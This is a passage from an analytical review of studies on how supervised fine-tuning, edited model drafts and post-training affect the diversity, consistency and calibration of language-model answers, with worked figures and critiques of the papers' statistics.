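A loss of variety seems most likely to matter for stories and contested values, and the broader data made little difference to either. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had an average Vendi Score of 6.9, or about seven effectively different stories. Both finished models scored 2.6. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset about subjective and multicultural preferences, the score fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both lines.

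The finished models worded their stories in more varied ways, though the content was similar. A measure of how many short word sequences are distinct rose from 0.23 for the base model to about 0.80 in both lines. On the PRISM prompts, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, according to a classifier that estimates whether statements contradict one another. The Instruct model's answers did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected different opinions or inconsistency.

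The models trained with RL alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity, so RL need not remove much of it, but they also improved much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models. Keeping a base model's diversity is easier if training barely changes what the model does. Some of the diversity that Think and Instruct lost consisted of wrong answers.

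The two lines behind the 62% and 38% figures started SFT from different models. Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after its own SFT, when it retained 38% of the base model's diversity. Diversity then rose to 62% during SFT on the broader data. This shows that SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them, but not what the broader data would have done to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues note that some of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model. The broader data's advantage also did not hold on every task, although the paper describes it as uniform across tasks. After SFT, the Instruct model was less diverse than the Think model on two of the three sets of general requests and level with it on one programming task.

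The two lines also differ in format, because Think models reason in writing before they answer. To see whether this explained their uniformity, the researchers made them answer without reasoning. They concluded that this restored no diversity, which their figures support for most tasks but not for summaries. On the three summary tasks, the Think model after SFT was 68% less diverse than the base model with reasoning but only about 28% less diverse without it, close to Instruct's 27%. The judge model also rated the summaries written without reasoning much lower, so some of the extra variety may have been errors. For summaries, at least, the breadth of the data may explain little of the gap between the two lines.

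The most important limitation for the question of draft editing is that models, not human editors, produced the demonstrations. Even the broader mix was only relatively broad, since all three models named as its sources came from one company. Human editing would probably have added variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that complete model drafts were strikingly alike, with short stories often beginning "I woke up...", but that participants rarely accepted them unchanged and that their changes substantially increased diversity. Incentives increased it further, though the effect was statistically significant only in the larger of two studies. Even with incentives, the texts were less diverse than those of people writing alone. If demonstrations follow the same pattern, edited drafts are more varied than raw model text but less varied than independent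 writing, and the loss in the Think line probably overstates what editing would cause.

### Planting metaphors in the training data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn most of this uniformity in pretraining. They first sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, another open family. The average cosine similarity of a model's answers was between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and between 0.81 and 0.84 after DPO and RL, which the researchers call a modest rise. The change is larger when measured as the distance remaining between answers, since DPO removed about a third of it in the Tülu models and about 14% in the Olmo models.

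If a model's outputs are very similar after SFT, SFT could have created the uniformity or exposed a uniformity already in the base model. To find out which, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general demonstrations from LIMA, a small public dataset, and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used the images the model later favoured. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each of the five subjects. The model had clear favourites for most of them, such as a river for time, although SFT had taught it only the format.

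In further training runs, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per subject. When the new metaphor used the model's most common image for the subject, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of samples, depending on the subject. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food metaphors at all. After training on a demonstration that began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", it still compared time to a river in 48% of samples. The researchers conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

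Those runs adjusted only a small set of added weights. The researchers repeated the experiment with all the model's weights, with these results:

| Subject | Favourite image | Its share before | After one more example of it | After one food metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | Shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | Map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
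| Hope | Seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Another result from Fortier and colleagues weakens the claim that SFT cannot introduce an answer. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor when the training set contained five to seven copies of it, which is less than 1% of the roughly 1,000 demonstrations. The final model had gone through the data 14 times, so it was trained on the metaphor 70 to 98 times. With a single copy, it was trained on the metaphor 14 times and did not adopt it. Fortier and colleagues regard even one copy as a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never occur in their SFT data. That is a fair reason to look for causes in pretraining, but a habit shared by the drafts in a large dataset might appear thousands of times.

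The argument for harm also does not depend on SFT introducing anything new. If a model's draft compares time to a river and the editor leaves the comparison in, the demonstration contains the kind of answer that a model picks up from a single example. When the share of river metaphors rises from 57% to 90%, as in the table, the chance that two sampled metaphors are both about rivers rises from about a third to about four fifths. Amplification on that scale would narrow the assistant's answers, even though the model favoured rivers from the start.

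Writing unusual demonstrations from scratch may make a model give its usual answers less often, even if it doesn't copy the demonstrations. After training on the food metaphors, the model never repeated them, but it used its most common image less often for all five subjects. The 4-point falls for doubt and hope could easily be chance, since each share is based on 100 samples from one training run. The 47-point fall for nostalgia is too large to be sampling error, although another training run might give a different figure.

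The researchers also looked for the same favourites in base models, which have had no SFT. When they asked for a metaphor through a plain sentence to complete, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, it compared time to a river in 87% of completions. With the same prompt, Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of completions, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. A few words in an assistant's style were enough to produce the uniformity that people usually attribute to training.

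### One-word answers from 105 models

If favourites come from pretraining, models from different laboratories might share them, since they learn from much of the same text. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 laboratories to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also just to pick a word. Each model received each prompt eight times and had to reply with one word, so Parikh could count exact matches without embeddings.

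Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies. Parikh compared 20 categories with an earlier study in which people listed members of each category. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies, compared with 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named oak first when listing trees. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

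These figures mostly describe how much models agree with each other rather than how diverse their responses are. They still matter for draft editing, because drafts from many models will add less variety than the number of models suggests if nearly all of them give the same answer when asked to name a tree.

Parikh also tested checkpoints from three open training pipelines, sampling 20 answers per prompt at each stage. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most common one among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, and ended at 57%. The entropy of the model's own answers fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 bits after SFT, roughly equivalent to going from nine equally likely answers to two and a half. SFT produced the largest change in all three pipelines.

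Part of that step is just learning to answer at all. To avoid measuring this, Parikh compared the probabilities that the base models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT raised the most common answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%. SFT strengthened an existing preference, which fits the account that Fortier and colleagues give.

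The word "serendipity" is a possible exception. The base version of the larger Olmo model never produced it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the model's most common choice, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and RL to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but a simulated random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. Parikh treats the connection as a correlation, and the base model may already have been able to produce the word, but too rarely for it to appear in 199 attempts.

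Two DeepSeek models that share a pretraining run differ widely in how often they repeat an answer. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2, which was developed from the same base through continued training and a new form of RL, did so in only 7. Since the models differ in more than their demonstrations, the comparison shows only that later training can make a large difference.

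### How both findings could hold

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data shapes the loss of diversity, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied SFT data would directly solve the problem. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed the data on very different scales. One compared sets of more than two million demonstrations, and the other added between one and seven examples to a set of about a thousand.

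The two teams also measure loss from different starting points. The drop from the base model to the model after SFT includes any effect of starting to answer like an assistant. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." produced much the same uniformity without any training, so even varied human demonstrations would probably cause part of the drop. The 62% loss in the Think line therefore overestimates the harm done by narrow data. The 24-point difference between Think and Instruct after SFT is a better guide, although the different starting points and formats affect it too.

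The findings may be compatible if a base model has several possible distributions of answers and demonstrations influence which of them it uses. The prompting experiments by Fortier and colleagues offer some support. When three well-known metaphors preceded the request, Llama's base model compared time to a river in 82% of samples and to a thief in 17%. With three less conventional metaphors instead, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the remaining 71% covered 26 different images, none of which came from the examples. The style of the examples affected how many of its available metaphors the model used.

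On this view, SFT on broad data could restore diversity to a collapsed model, as it seems to have done in Olmo 3, without teaching it any new answers. The model might also rarely learn an odd metaphor that appears in only one of a thousand demonstrations. Edited drafts would then harm the model by steering it towards its most conventional distribution, and demonstrations from independent writers would help by steering it away.

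The cross-entropy argument leaves unclear where the conventional distribution comes from. Pretraining minimises the same loss, so a base model should reproduce the spread of the text it learned from. Yet the models' favourite answers are not just the most common words. Parikh calculated that if models chose answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text, the favourite would make up 12% of answers on average, but it actually made up 63%. Recent pretraining data may include many answers from earlier assistants, and an assistant's opening phrase may lead a model to imitate those in particular. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the other models to converge. If they are right, text written by earlier models causes part of the apparent effect of pretraining.

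An experiment that changed only how varied the answers are across a whole dataset would settle the matter. Two copies of one base model would learn from the same prompts in the same format, one with varied answers and the other with uniform ones. If the first copy gave more varied answers to new prompts, the breadth of demonstrations would matter even though single examples do not. If both copies settled on the river at about the same rate, the base model would be the main cause and draft editing a minor one. Fortier and colleagues say they did not test such shifts in the overall data, and Karouzos and colleagues also call for direct tests of data composition.

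### Edited drafts compared with writing from scratch

An even more direct test would train one assistant on edited drafts and an otherwise identical one on answers people wrote from scratch. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no such experiment, but a wider search might.

The closest study is *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, which compares human-written with model-written data for fine-tuning. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones, and their vocabulary grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. The human data scored 0.971 for semantic diversity and the model-written data 0.951, with hardly any difference between models. This 2% gap looks negligible beside the losses in Olmo 3, but a score taken over a whole dataset may mainly reflect how much the prompts differ. If so, it is a poor measure of how many different answers each prompt might have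 received. The study also doesn't cover model-written text that a person has corrected.

The amount of edited data makes the result harder to predict. The 14,461 edited answers in *HelpSteer3* would be well under 1% of the demonstrations that the Think line used, so they would change the overall proportions only slightly. But fewer than a thousand demonstrations were enough to bring out Llama's usual metaphors, so a laboratory that fine-tunes on a small, carefully edited set could see a larger effect. DPO also erased most of the difference between the two Olmo lines, so a gap between the two assistants after SFT might disappear before anyone uses them.

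## The case for convergence in factual and safety-critical answers

Even if editing drafts makes the demonstrations less varied, and the assistant's answers less varied as a result, the argument for harm still depends on its third premise, that this makes the assistant worse at something that matters. For questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", it is hard to see how less variety would make the assistant worse. A developer who mainly wants reliable answers to factual and medical questions might even prefer uniform demonstrations.

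### Rare bad answers at scale

An assistant that handles a million requests and answers 99% of them acceptably gives 10,000 bad answers, while one that answers 99.99% acceptably gives 100. A person who asks one question would hardly notice the difference, since either assistant will almost certainly answer well. But the developer is responsible for all million answers, and in medicine the harm from a single bad one can outweigh the benefit of slightly better phrasing in all the others.

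The difference also shows when people ask the same question repeatedly. If each answer is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad answer among k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For ten answers, this chance is 9.6% when p is 1% and 0.1% when p is 0.01%.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this kind. Its researchers had each model answer 60 clinical cases ten times, scored every answer, and calculated the expected worst score among k of the ten. At k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, had fallen by about a third, while the scores of Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B had fallen by two thirds. A worst-of-ten score drops whenever answers vary at all, so the drop alone does not show that the worst answers were dangerous, but differences in phrasing seem unlikely to explain a drop of two thirds.

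Models can also refuse a request once and comply with it another time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at temperatures between 0 and 1. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests. This range includes requests where only one label differed, so it makes the models look less consistent than they usually were. Only 7% to 12% of the requests had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20. Some changes also came from the judging, since two judge models disagreed on about a tenth of the responses they both labelled.

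The models were least consistent where the right response is debatable. By Larsen's threshold of 16 labels in 20, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, and none of the requests about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm. The evidence is thin, because there were only 15 self-harm requests and a keyword search had picked them out. But the explanation fits the cross-entropy argument, which implies that consistent demonstrations should make a model's responses more predictable.

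A model can be predictable without being safe. Gemma 3 12B gave the most stable responses of the four models but refused least often, 78.5% of the time. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time but changed its response on more of the requests than Gemma did. Uniform demonstrations would therefore help only if they teach the right response.

### How much of the lost variety was error

If narrowing on factual tasks were just the disappearance of wrong answers, there would be nothing to regret. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six of their tasks, those whose answers a program can check. They marked each of a model's 16 answers to a prompt as correct or incorrect and calculated the average embedding distance twice, once over all the answers (Dₐ) and once over the correct ones only (D_c), provided there were at least two. The gap between Dₐ and D_c is the variety that errors contribute. The total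 fall in diversity between two models therefore has two parts:

fall in Dₐ = fall in D_c + fall in (Dₐ − D_c)

The fall in D_c is residual narrowing, and the fall in the gap between Dₐ and D_c is quality filtering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Dₐ fell by 0.094, from 0.172 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.078 for the finished Instruct model. D_c fell by 0.061, from 0.135 to 0.074, so residual narrowing accounts for 65% of the fall in Dₐ.

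In their discussion, Karouzos and colleagues put the residual share at under 10% on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, both programming benchmarks. They put it at 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can check, such as rules about format. The table shows the same calculation for each task, using the distances they report for the finished Instruct model.

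| Task | Distance among all answers, base → Instruct | Distance among correct answers, base → Instruct | Residual share from these distances | Residual share stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
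| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |

The smaller discrepancies could arise if the stated figures average over several models. The MBPP discrepancy seems too large for that explanation, and the finished Think model gives 65%, which is no closer to 38%. Since 38 and 62 add up to 100, the stated figure may be the share due to quality filtering. The paper's measure of structural differences between correct programs also supports the higher figure. It breaks each program into its grammatical parts and scores each pair from 0 (identical structure) to 1 (no parts in common). On MBPP this score fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and fell only to 0.53 in Think.

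On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was broken code, but on the other five tasks, most of the loss remains when only correct answers are compared. So even on checkable tasks, narrowing usually reduces the variety of correct answers as well as removing mistakes.

The method has weaknesses, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. The HumanEval figure rests on few problems, because the base model wrote a correct program for only 14% of them (about 23 of 164) in 16 attempts at each. The paper elsewhere gives the base model an average accuracy of 18%, and the two figures can't both be right. The problems that a weak model solves at least twice are also likely to be the easy ones, so the base model's correct answers and the finished model's come from different sets of problems. On IFEval, "correct" means only that an answer obeyed the constraint. A foolish answer of the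 required length therefore counts as correct, and if training removes such answers, the calculation counts the loss as residual narrowing.

Residual narrowing can also result from training that makes a model more accurate. Suppose a model counts the divisors of a number by listing them half the time, which gives the right answer in 80% of cases, and by using prime factors the other half, which gives it in 95%. If training makes it use prime factors every time, its overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 95%. Among the correct answers, the share that use a list falls from 46% to zero, which counts as residual narrowing even though accuracy improved. A residual share of 65% is therefore an upper estimate of the variety that the model lost without becoming more accurate.

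### Training on answers in a consistent style

Uniform demonstrations may also simply be better teaching material. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, compared three kinds of demonstration. They began with answers that people had written to programming questions on the website Stack Exchange and to the general requests in LIMA. A chat model then rewrote some of these answers while keeping their meaning, and answered other prompts afresh without seeing what a person had written. The researchers fine-tuned one model on each kind of programming data and another on each kind of general data. With GPT-3.5 as the chat model, the results were:

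| Who wrote the demonstrations | Programs correct at the first attempt | Programs correct within ten attempts | General requests on which the trained model beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.6% | 41.6% | 1.9% |
| People, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 46.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 31.0% | 47.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 rated samples of the three kinds about equally helpful and correct, so better content doesn't obviously explain the gains. For programming, most of the improvement came from rewriting, which left the substance of the human answers unchanged. The middle column matters most here. These models did better both at the first attempt and over ten, whereas a model that had gained reliability by losing alternatives might have done better at the first attempt but worse over ten.

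Li, Hua and colleagues attribute the gains to consistency in form, such as sentence structure, punctuation and the use of bullet points, and in how surprising an answer's content is. When asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 reliably proposed standard ones such as merge sort. People's suggestions ranged from those to StoogeSort, a notoriously slow method that an assistant can leave out with little loss to programmers.

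Other explanations are possible, however. The answers that GPT-3.5 wrote alone were more predictable as well as more consistent, and a model may learn more easily from text that resembles what it would have written. For the general requests, another chat model picked the winning answers, and it may have favored prose written by a chat model. Moreover, the researchers measured consistency across prompts. Demonstrations can be consistent in layout and tone and still teach two ways to count divisors, so a developer could get this benefit without giving up functional diversity.

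Consistency also doesn't make up for bad content, according to *SCAR*. Programming answers from a weaker model, Llama 2 13B, were uniform in style but scored 1.7 for correctness, compared with 3.7 for the human answers. The model trained on them solved 26.4% of problems at the first attempt, slightly fewer than the model trained on human answers. The small size of this gap is perhaps more surprising, given how much lower the weaker model's answers scored for correctness.

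In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) had models edit solutions written by people, the reverse of people editing model drafts. Volunteers with experience of mathematics competitions wrote detailed solutions to 50 problems and revised them through four versions. The researchers trained a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. After training on the final version, it was right in 4.5% of attempts. The researchers then had a model edit the same solutions, telling it to keep the text and add signs of reasoning such as self-checks. Training on these edited solutions raised accuracy to 7.8%, or to 10.0% when the editing prompt included examples. Both results were below the 11.7% of an existing mathematics model and the 19.3% that Qwen2.5-32B reached after training on 50 solutions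 by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length.

The researchers suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made their solutions hard to learn from, and that editing helped by making the structure more consistent. Their other results cast doubt on this. In the second version, the volunteers had already divided every solution into labelled phases, and accuracy fell from 5.5% to 5.0%. The third version added another standard section, and accuracy fell to 3.9%. Editing also shortened the solutions, from an average of 3,171 tokens to 2,591 with one prompt and 1,367 with the other, because the model cut repetition despite its instructions. Editing may therefore have helped just by making the solutions tidier. With 50 problems and one base model, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

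If consistency helps, draft editing looks like a sensible compromise, because it keeps most of the model's wording while a person removes the mistakes. However, neither *SCAR* nor Du and colleagues tested that combination, and its value depends on how many mistakes people remove.

### When the agreed answer is wrong

Suppose users ask each of 1,000 questions 1,000 times. One assistant is right 99% of the time on every question, so it gives 10,000 wrong answers, about ten per question. Another always gives the same answer to the same question and is wrong on ten of the 1,000. It also gives 10,000 wrong answers, but it misleads everyone who asks one of those ten questions. Users might discover the first assistant's mistakes by asking again or comparing answers with a friend, but neither would expose the second assistant's mistakes.

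Majority voting uses this difference by sampling several answers and returning the most common one. This makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be returned, whether it is right or wrong. If each sample is right 80% of the time, the majority of three independent samples is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, accuracy falls to 35.2%.

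Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think gained less partly because it had little room to improve, but the variety of a model's answers also seems to matter. On algebra, the Think model, made to answer without written reasoning, had the same accuracy of about 49% as a model that had gone through RL alone, but the RL model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Voting added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL model.

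The trained model, Think, is the better choice, though, for someone who only wants the right number. One attempt by Think was right more often than a vote among sixteen varied attempts by the base model.

Voting lowered accuracy for every model that Karouzos and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They explain that a model settles confidently on the misconception, so a loss of diversity amplifies the error. The figures support only part of this explanation. Every model was right on just 7% to 12% of single attempts, so its most common answer was usually wrong, and voting selects that answer. But the diverse base model lost 1.4 points from voting, while the much narrower Instruct model lost 0.1. The largest loss, 4 points, was in a model trained with RL alone, which had kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. These results show that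 voting lowers accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong, but not that narrowing made that answer wrong.

A different result on the same questions is more worrying. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 28.5% in the base model to 19.3% in Think and 19.6% in Instruct, while accuracy on a single attempt fell by less than 2 points. Training seems to have removed some of the rare correct answers and left the misconceptions in place. However, accuracy this low suggests that answers were matched strictly. If so, the base model's more varied phrasing could explain some of its extra matches.

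Draft editing might produce the same pattern if editors miss the errors that sound most plausible. Suppose a model's drafts are wrong on 10% of prompts and editors catch four in five of those errors, while people writing from scratch are wrong on 4%. The edited set then has errors in 2% of its demonstrations, half as many as the set written from scratch. If editors catch only half the errors, the edited set has errors in 5% and is slightly worse. These catch rates are invented, and the real one may determine which method produces fewer errors. A laboratory could measure it by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the editors correct. The editors for *HelpSteer3* had a reason to overlook faults that would take long to fix, so it would be unwise to assume that the rate is high.

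Edited drafts with a 2% error rate could do more harm than human-written answers with a 4% error rate, depending on which errors remain. The errors people make on their own would be scattered, while those left in a model's drafts may be the same few misconceptions, repeated across prompts. A widespread misconception resembles the river metaphor more than the sandwich in the experiments by Fortier and colleagues, because it probably appeared many times in the base model's training data. A few more examples could therefore strengthen it.

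Some missed errors do little harm. When Du and colleagues trained their base model on 50 of QwQ's solutions that ended in wrong answers, it scored 21.2%, compared with 19.3% after training on 50 that ended in right ones. A model mainly learns a way of working from a long solution, and a mistake near the end leaves most of that intact. But if a demonstration names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the false fact is all the model can learn from it.

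### Different routes to one answer

An assistant can tell every user that 196 has nine divisors while varying the method it uses to find them. For many users the method is irrelevant, but for anyone who wants to check the answer, a second method is valuable because it tends to fail for different reasons. If listing and factoring each fail independently on 10% of problems, they agree on a wrong answer in at most 1%. An assistant that always makes a list may repeat the same mistake, so two of its runs could agree on a wrong answer in up to 10% of problems. Convergence on the more accurate method improves the typical answer, but it makes agreement between answers weaker evidence that they are right.

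Convergence probably does little harm where answers can be checked mechanically, but it may do some. On HumanEval, the finished Think model solved 87.7% of problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. When each model had 16 attempts and a test to pick out a working program, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to Think's solutions being nearly identical. The gap is only about four problems, so it is weak evidence. Their diversity figures also cover only final answers, so they don't measure how many approaches Think tries before settling on one.

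A developer can get uniform answers to factual questions from a model whose other answers vary. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of harmful requests whose label changed across five runs from 23.6% to 5.1%. A developer can use a low temperature, or a vote among several samples, for questions about doses and capitals but not for requests for metaphors. Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety that training has removed. Going from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the Olmo 3 base model's diversity by only about an eighth, far less than SFT removed in the Think line. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, neither a low temperature nor a vote will correct it, so developers still need accurate demonstrations. The case for convergence is therefore strongest where it calls for accurate demonstrations, and draft editing may or may not make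 them more accurate.

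## Whether the assistant's confidence still matches its accuracy

A wrong answer does less damage when the assistant signals that it might be wrong. If an assistant tells a patient that two drugs are safe together but adds that it is only 60% sure, a careful patient will ask a pharmacist. The warning is useful only if the assistant is right about 60% of the time when it says it is 60% sure. Calibration is this match between confidence and accuracy, and narrow demonstrations could damage it without making the assistant less accurate.

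### What an assistant's confidence can mean

Confidence can refer to token probabilities, which a model computes as it writes and users rarely see. It can also refer to stated confidence, such as "I'm about 80% sure", or to agreement, which is how often the assistant's answers match when someone asks the same question several times.

A model can be well calibrated in one of these senses and badly in another. If an answer is a single token and the model samples at temperature 1, the answer's frequency over many samples approaches its token probability. With longer answers the two diverge, because a model can word one claim in many ways and the probability is split among them. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by counting claims instead of wordings. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a second model groups the answers that imply each other, and the score is the entropy of the groups' shares.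 For example, if a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra six times and Sydney four times, the score is 0.67. If it answers Sydney all ten times, the score is 0, even though the answer is wrong.

Researchers usually report expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better on both measures.

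Draft editing could affect all three kinds of confidence. SFT pushes token probabilities towards the shares in the data, so if editing has made one answer artificially common, its probability will be too high. Stated confidence may become less accurate if a draft makes a flat assertion where an unsure person would have written "probably", and the editor doesn't change it. Agreement among samples is the most vulnerable because it depends directly on response diversity. If the model stops producing alternative answers, its samples will agree even in cases where disagreement would have signalled an error.

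### Ten annotators and one draft

Suppose ten annotators independently answer an uncertain question. Six say A and four say B, and A is right 60% of the time on questions like this one. A model that learns these proportions gives A a probability of 0.6. Its expected Brier score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Now suppose all ten edit a draft that says A, and three of the four who would have said B let it stand. Nine of the ten answers then say A, and the model learns a probability of 0.9. Its expected Brier score worsens to

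0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

The model's best guess is A in both cases, so a test of accuracy would show no change. But the chance that ten samples all give A rises from 0.6% to 35%, so someone who treats disagreement among samples as a warning would see none about a third of the time.

Most training sets have only one answer per question, but a model can still learn overconfidence across questions. If the drafts contain a model's best guesses, and annotators accept 90% of guesses that are right only 60% of the time, SFT trains the model to assign its guesses too much probability.

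In the example, annotators disagree because the answer is uncertain, but in practice they may disagree because some are careless or ignorant. If A is certainly right and the four dissenters are wrong, the model trained on independent answers has a Brier score of 0.16 and the one trained on edited drafts has 0.01, so editing has improved calibration. With these proportions, a learned probability of 0.9 is closer to the truth than 0.6 if the draft is right more than 75% of the time on questions where people would have split six to four. A laboratory whose drafts come from a model much better informed than its annotators might well be above that threshold.

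Some evidence suggests that people leave a model's answers unchanged. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators attached labels to quotations, and a label counted if at least three of five people chose it. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap between their labels and GPT-4's rose by 40% or more. The tasks were subjective, so the result does not show whether the suggestions were better than the labels they replaced.

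### Calibration before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with the versions their developers had trained as assistants. It tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base → assistant | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
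|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

Every assistant was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. It was still 0.19 when the researchers removed the chat formatting, so most of the increase comes from the models' weights.

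The figures for stated confidence are harder to interpret. The researchers asked each model how sure it was of each of the four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that claimed 86% confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.61, the assistants' average. That is a poor result, but it doesn't measure how far to trust the answer an assistant chooses.

Results are similar for questions without fixed options. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of base models and assistants on 22,267 factual questions, using the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. ECE was higher for the assistant in every pair, and in the worst case it rose from 0.017 to 0.264. The paper emphasises that errors made with at least 95% confidence were 10 to 35 times as common among the assistants, but the assistants also gave about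 two to four times as many correct answers with that much confidence. A fairer measure is the share of these highly confident answers that were right, which was 96% to 97% for the base models and 74% to 89% for the assistants, based on the paper's counts. Those counts need some caution, because the paper reports both 1,768 and 924 confident errors for the Qwen3-8B assistant on what seems to be the same test.

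Both comparisons cover everything that happened after pretraining, so they can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested the methods separately by training copies of one assistant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data with SFT, DPO or RL. Average expected calibration error over seven tasks fell from 0.163 before this training to 0.034 after SFT, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after RL.

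SFT therefore need not harm calibration, and here it repaired the calibration of a model that had already gone through RL. The researchers explain this with the cross-entropy argument, which implies good calibration if the data represent the task. Their data represented it unusually well, covering the same seven tasks as the test and including questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Edited drafts may not represent the task, as with the ten annotators. Still, many of the demonstrations in this experiment were the model's own solutions, which the researchers had filtered for correctness. Model-written text is evidently compatible with good calibration when the answers have been checked.

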